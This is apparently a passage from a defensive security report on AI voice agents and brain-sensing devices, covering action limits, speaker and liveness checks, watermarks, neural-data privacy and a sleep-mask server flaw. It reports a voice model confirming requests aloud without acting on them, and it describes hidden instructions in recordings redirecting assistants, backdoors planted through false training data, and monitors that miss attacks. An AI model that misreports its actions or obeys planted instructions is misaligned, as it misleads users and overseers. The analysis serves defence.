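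Requiring confirmation before a consequential action stopped some of the laboratory attacks on voice agents. Confirmation is weaker when the voice model itself asks the question aloud, because what the model says can differ from what the system does. Diario TI reports that, according to some developers, GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without handing it to the text model. The opposite error, acting without asking, would be worse. It is safer for ordinary software to hold the action, display the actual recipient or amount, and wait for the user to tap a button. A tap is better than a spoken answer because an attacker's recording could include the word "yes".

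### Why limits on actions carry over best

Suppose an application lets a model choose only from a set A of actions, and h(a) is the most harm that action a can do. If the application takes one action for each input x, then for any x that an attacker finds,

harm from the action ≤ max h(a), taken over all a in A

because the application blocks every other action. The right-hand side contains neither the input nor the model. The limit is therefore the same for a typed sentence, an inaudible sound and a forged brain signal, and it holds against an adaptive attacker. A filter works differently. It lowers the chance that an attack gets through, and that chance can change greatly with the type of input, as the tests of text defences on speech found.

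When the assistant summarises a meeting and emails the tasks to Ana, the application can allow email only to people who were invited. A hidden instruction in the recording then cannot make the assistant send the summary to an outsider. A wheelchair's controller can cap the speed at 0.3 metres a second and each command at half a second, so one wrong command moves the chair by at most 15 centimetres, whatever caused the error.

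Only the design principle carries over, because each product has its own list of actions. Ordinary software or hardware that the model cannot change must also enforce the limit. An instruction not to email strangers is only another warning, and an attack on the model may override it.

Limiting an AI system's actions does little when the answer itself causes harm. A voice assistant with no tools can still give dangerous advice or encourage a lonely user to depend on it, and most of the categories in OpenAI's tests cover harms of this kind. Similarly, a false diagnosis from an altered ECG causes harm once a doctor believes it.

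Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Twenty wrong commands in a row move the slow wheelchair three metres, enough to reach a road, so the controller needs to limit total movement as well as each step. The read-only coding agent cannot damage a project, but it might read a password in one of the files and pass it to the voice model, which would speak it aloud.

Restricting some devices does not make them safe. A patient may die if a heart monitor fails to raise an alarm, and someone who communicates only through a speller can no longer do so if the system blocks too much. For these devices, h has to include the harm of doing nothing, and the smallest set of actions may not be the safest.

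### Evidence of where a signal came from

Permissions often depend on who gave the command, so the system needs evidence about the signal's source.

A speaker check compares a voice with stored recordings of the device's owner. It can stop a visitor from unlocking the door by talking to the owner's assistant, but a replayed recording or a good voice clone may still pass. The check also doesn't help in the meeting example, because the real owner makes the request and the attack is in the material.

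A liveness test checks for signs that a person is speaking live. The system might ask the caller to repeat four random words, which an old recording is very unlikely to contain. A cloning program that speaks whatever its operator types could pass this test, so the system would also have to check for traces of synthetic speech. Tests of such a system should include a cloned voice that answers the challenge in real time, since a capable attacker would use one.

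Some companies mark the speech that their own models generate. OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that supported audio from GPT-Live now carries a SynthID watermark, which its public verification tool can detect. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a machine produced the audio, but its absence proves very little, because the speech could come from a person or another company's model. The watermark is not a sign of fraud, now that businesses can legitimately use GPT-Live for phone calls. Before relying on the tool, a bank would want to know whether the watermark survives telephone compression.

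For body signals, engineers can have the sensor add a digital signature and a time stamp to each block of readings, so that the receiving software rejects blocks that someone has altered or recorded earlier. This protects the readings only after the sensor signs them. The signature proves that the readings came from that device, but not that they came from a brain, so a headset would also sign a radio signal that its electrode wires had picked up. Detecting that requires a second sensor that measures the same body in a different way.

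A device that decodes speech from brain activity might also turn private inner speech into text. A mental unlock phrase is meant to prevent this by blocking the decoder's output until the user imagines saying the phrase. Unlike most brain patterns, the phrase can be replaced if it leaks.

An unlock phrase needs a very low false-detection rate because the decoder checks for it continuously. If the decoder checks once a second and wrongly detects the phrase in one check out of 10,000, it unlocks by mistake about every 2.8 hours. The phrase is also weak protection against an attacker who controls the signal, because they could record the brain activity that unlocks the decoder and replay it later. Signing and time-stamping the readings as well would block a replay over the wireless link, but not one through the electrodes.

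### What makers of brain-sensing devices promise

None of these checks restricts the company that makes the device. For a year-long investigation published in November 2026, journalists at the magazine *Science* reviewed the privacy policies of 57 companies that collect brain data (Bradbury, 2026, *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*). Only six companies explicitly ruled out selling users' brain data. More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a new owner if the company was sold. Eleven had a policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had none, so about a quarter of the companies made no written promise about recordings from the device. Mediafax adds that most of the policies allowed companies to share some anonymised information with third parties, but did not always make clear whether this included brain recordings.

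The review measured what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. A company may never sell data even though its policy permits it, and an excellent policy doesn't guarantee good security. The result still matters for security because these companies hold the recordings and could misuse them without attacking any system.

Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' EEG recordings, although its policy did not explicitly mention this use. After questions from *Science*, the company agreed that it should tell users and changed the policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, another maker, Emotiv, also trains a model partly on customers' recordings. Emotiv now discloses this and requires customers to opt in. People whose recordings were already used to train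 a model have little remedy, because removing the influence of particular data after training is very hard.

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training. Bradbury questions whether that is enough, because researchers have identified people from their EEG. The poor results for resting EEG as a login don't rule out this kind of identification, because a login has to decide from one short recording and make few mistakes. Someone trying to identify a sleeper could use months of recordings and would benefit from being right even part of the time.

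Consumer headsets are more limited than hospital equipment. Most have one to six electrodes, while clinical systems typically have 19 to 25, according to Tom's Hardware. The headsets cannot read thoughts, but small amounts of information add up when companies have collected tens of millions of hours of recordings.

Training on customers' recordings also gives outsiders a way into the training data. Anyone who owns a headset, or can imitate one, may be able to contribute false recordings, which is the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Paying for recordings would give people another reason to submit false ones. Mediafax describes a platform that the Chinese company MATRIX is developing, through which people could sell access to their sleep data, including to AI developers. Some sellers would be tempted to submit synthetic recordings, so a buyer would need to check that each recording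 came from a real sleeper.

US federal law does not force companies to make any of these promises. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), the only federal rule for neural data is a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not require a privacy policy or give people a right to see or delete their data. The law firm also cites a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to allow access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. California and Colorado now treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and Chile has introduced special protections.

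### Software flaws in brain-sensing devices

In 2022 a research team found more than 300 vulnerabilities in the software of consumer brain-computer headsets. Madhavapeddy, one of the researchers, looks back on this work in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The total covers several layers of software on more than one device, and it counts a trivial flaw the same as one that gives an attacker full control. Manufacturers may have fixed many of the flaws since. The total is therefore better evidence of how little attention the software had received than of the risk from any headset on sale now.

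In 2022 the team proposed information flow control as a defence, in which the system labels data by its source and restricts where each kind may go. It could stop a meditation app from sending raw EEG to an advertiser. Madhavapeddy thinks it solves only the systems half of the problem, since a forged signal can follow a permitted route. He knows of no published protection against some of the newer NERVE attacks, such as shifting a signal by a fraction of a second so that the decoder misses the part it needs.

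*My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker* describes a more recent case. The mask's owner, aimilios, asked Claude to build a better control panel because the official app kept disconnecting. Claude found that every copy of the app contained the same login details for the company's server. With these, aimilios could receive data from about 25 active devices, some of them air-quality monitors and room sensors. He captured a few minutes of EEG from two strangers who were apparently asleep.

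The same server carried commands to the masks, which can electrically stimulate the muscles around the eyes. The engineer concluded that he could have sent impulses to sleeping strangers. He told the company about the flaw but did not name the company publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* identifies him as Aimilios Hatzistamou, an AI engineer.

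This required no adversarial perturbation, and the mask's command path contained no AI model to defend. Giving each device separate login details that allowed access only to its own data would have fixed the vulnerability. Building a stimulation limit into the mask that nobody could change remotely would have reduced the danger even while the vulnerability remained. A company that concentrated on protecting its EEG decoder would have missed both measures.

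The owner also did not need to be a specialist in wireless devices. By his account, Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly all of the technical work in about 30 minutes. That model was current in early 2026 and newer ones are considerably more capable, so manufacturers should assume that any curious customer can find similar flaws. Manufacturers can run the same search before selling the device.

### What an incident would prove

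In the sleep mask case, one person used a flaw to see strangers' data, but it is not a known attack because he reported the flaw and did not set out to harm anyone. Interaxon's case involved no intruder. Counting both as attacks in an incident record would exaggerate the threat from outsiders and obscure the companies' conduct. Voice-cloning scams also need a separate count, because a criminal who imitates a grandson's voice on the telephone deceives a person, while one who plays the same voice to a bank's speaker check deceives a machine, and the two require different defences.

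A confirmed attack on a deployed system would prove that someone had the motive and the access, and that the method worked outside a laboratory. It would provide little evidence of how common such attacks are, but one case would be enough to justify fixing the weakness it exploited, especially if the fix is easy.

An absence of public reports would prove much less. If each attack has a 1% chance of being recognised and publicly reported, the chance that 100 independent attacks produce no reports is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For these inputs, the true chance of a report could be below 1%, because users may mistake an attack for an ordinary decoding error and transcripts don't record changes to the sound.

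Companies could produce better evidence than news reports do. OpenAI says its monitoring lets it measure how common abuse is on GPT-Live, although it can count only the abuse that its monitors recognise. A company can estimate the rest by planting test attacks in its own traffic. If the monitors catch 20 of 100 planted attacks and ten real ones in the same month, the total number of real attacks is probably near 50. This estimate is reliable only if the planted attacks are about as hard to detect as the real ones.
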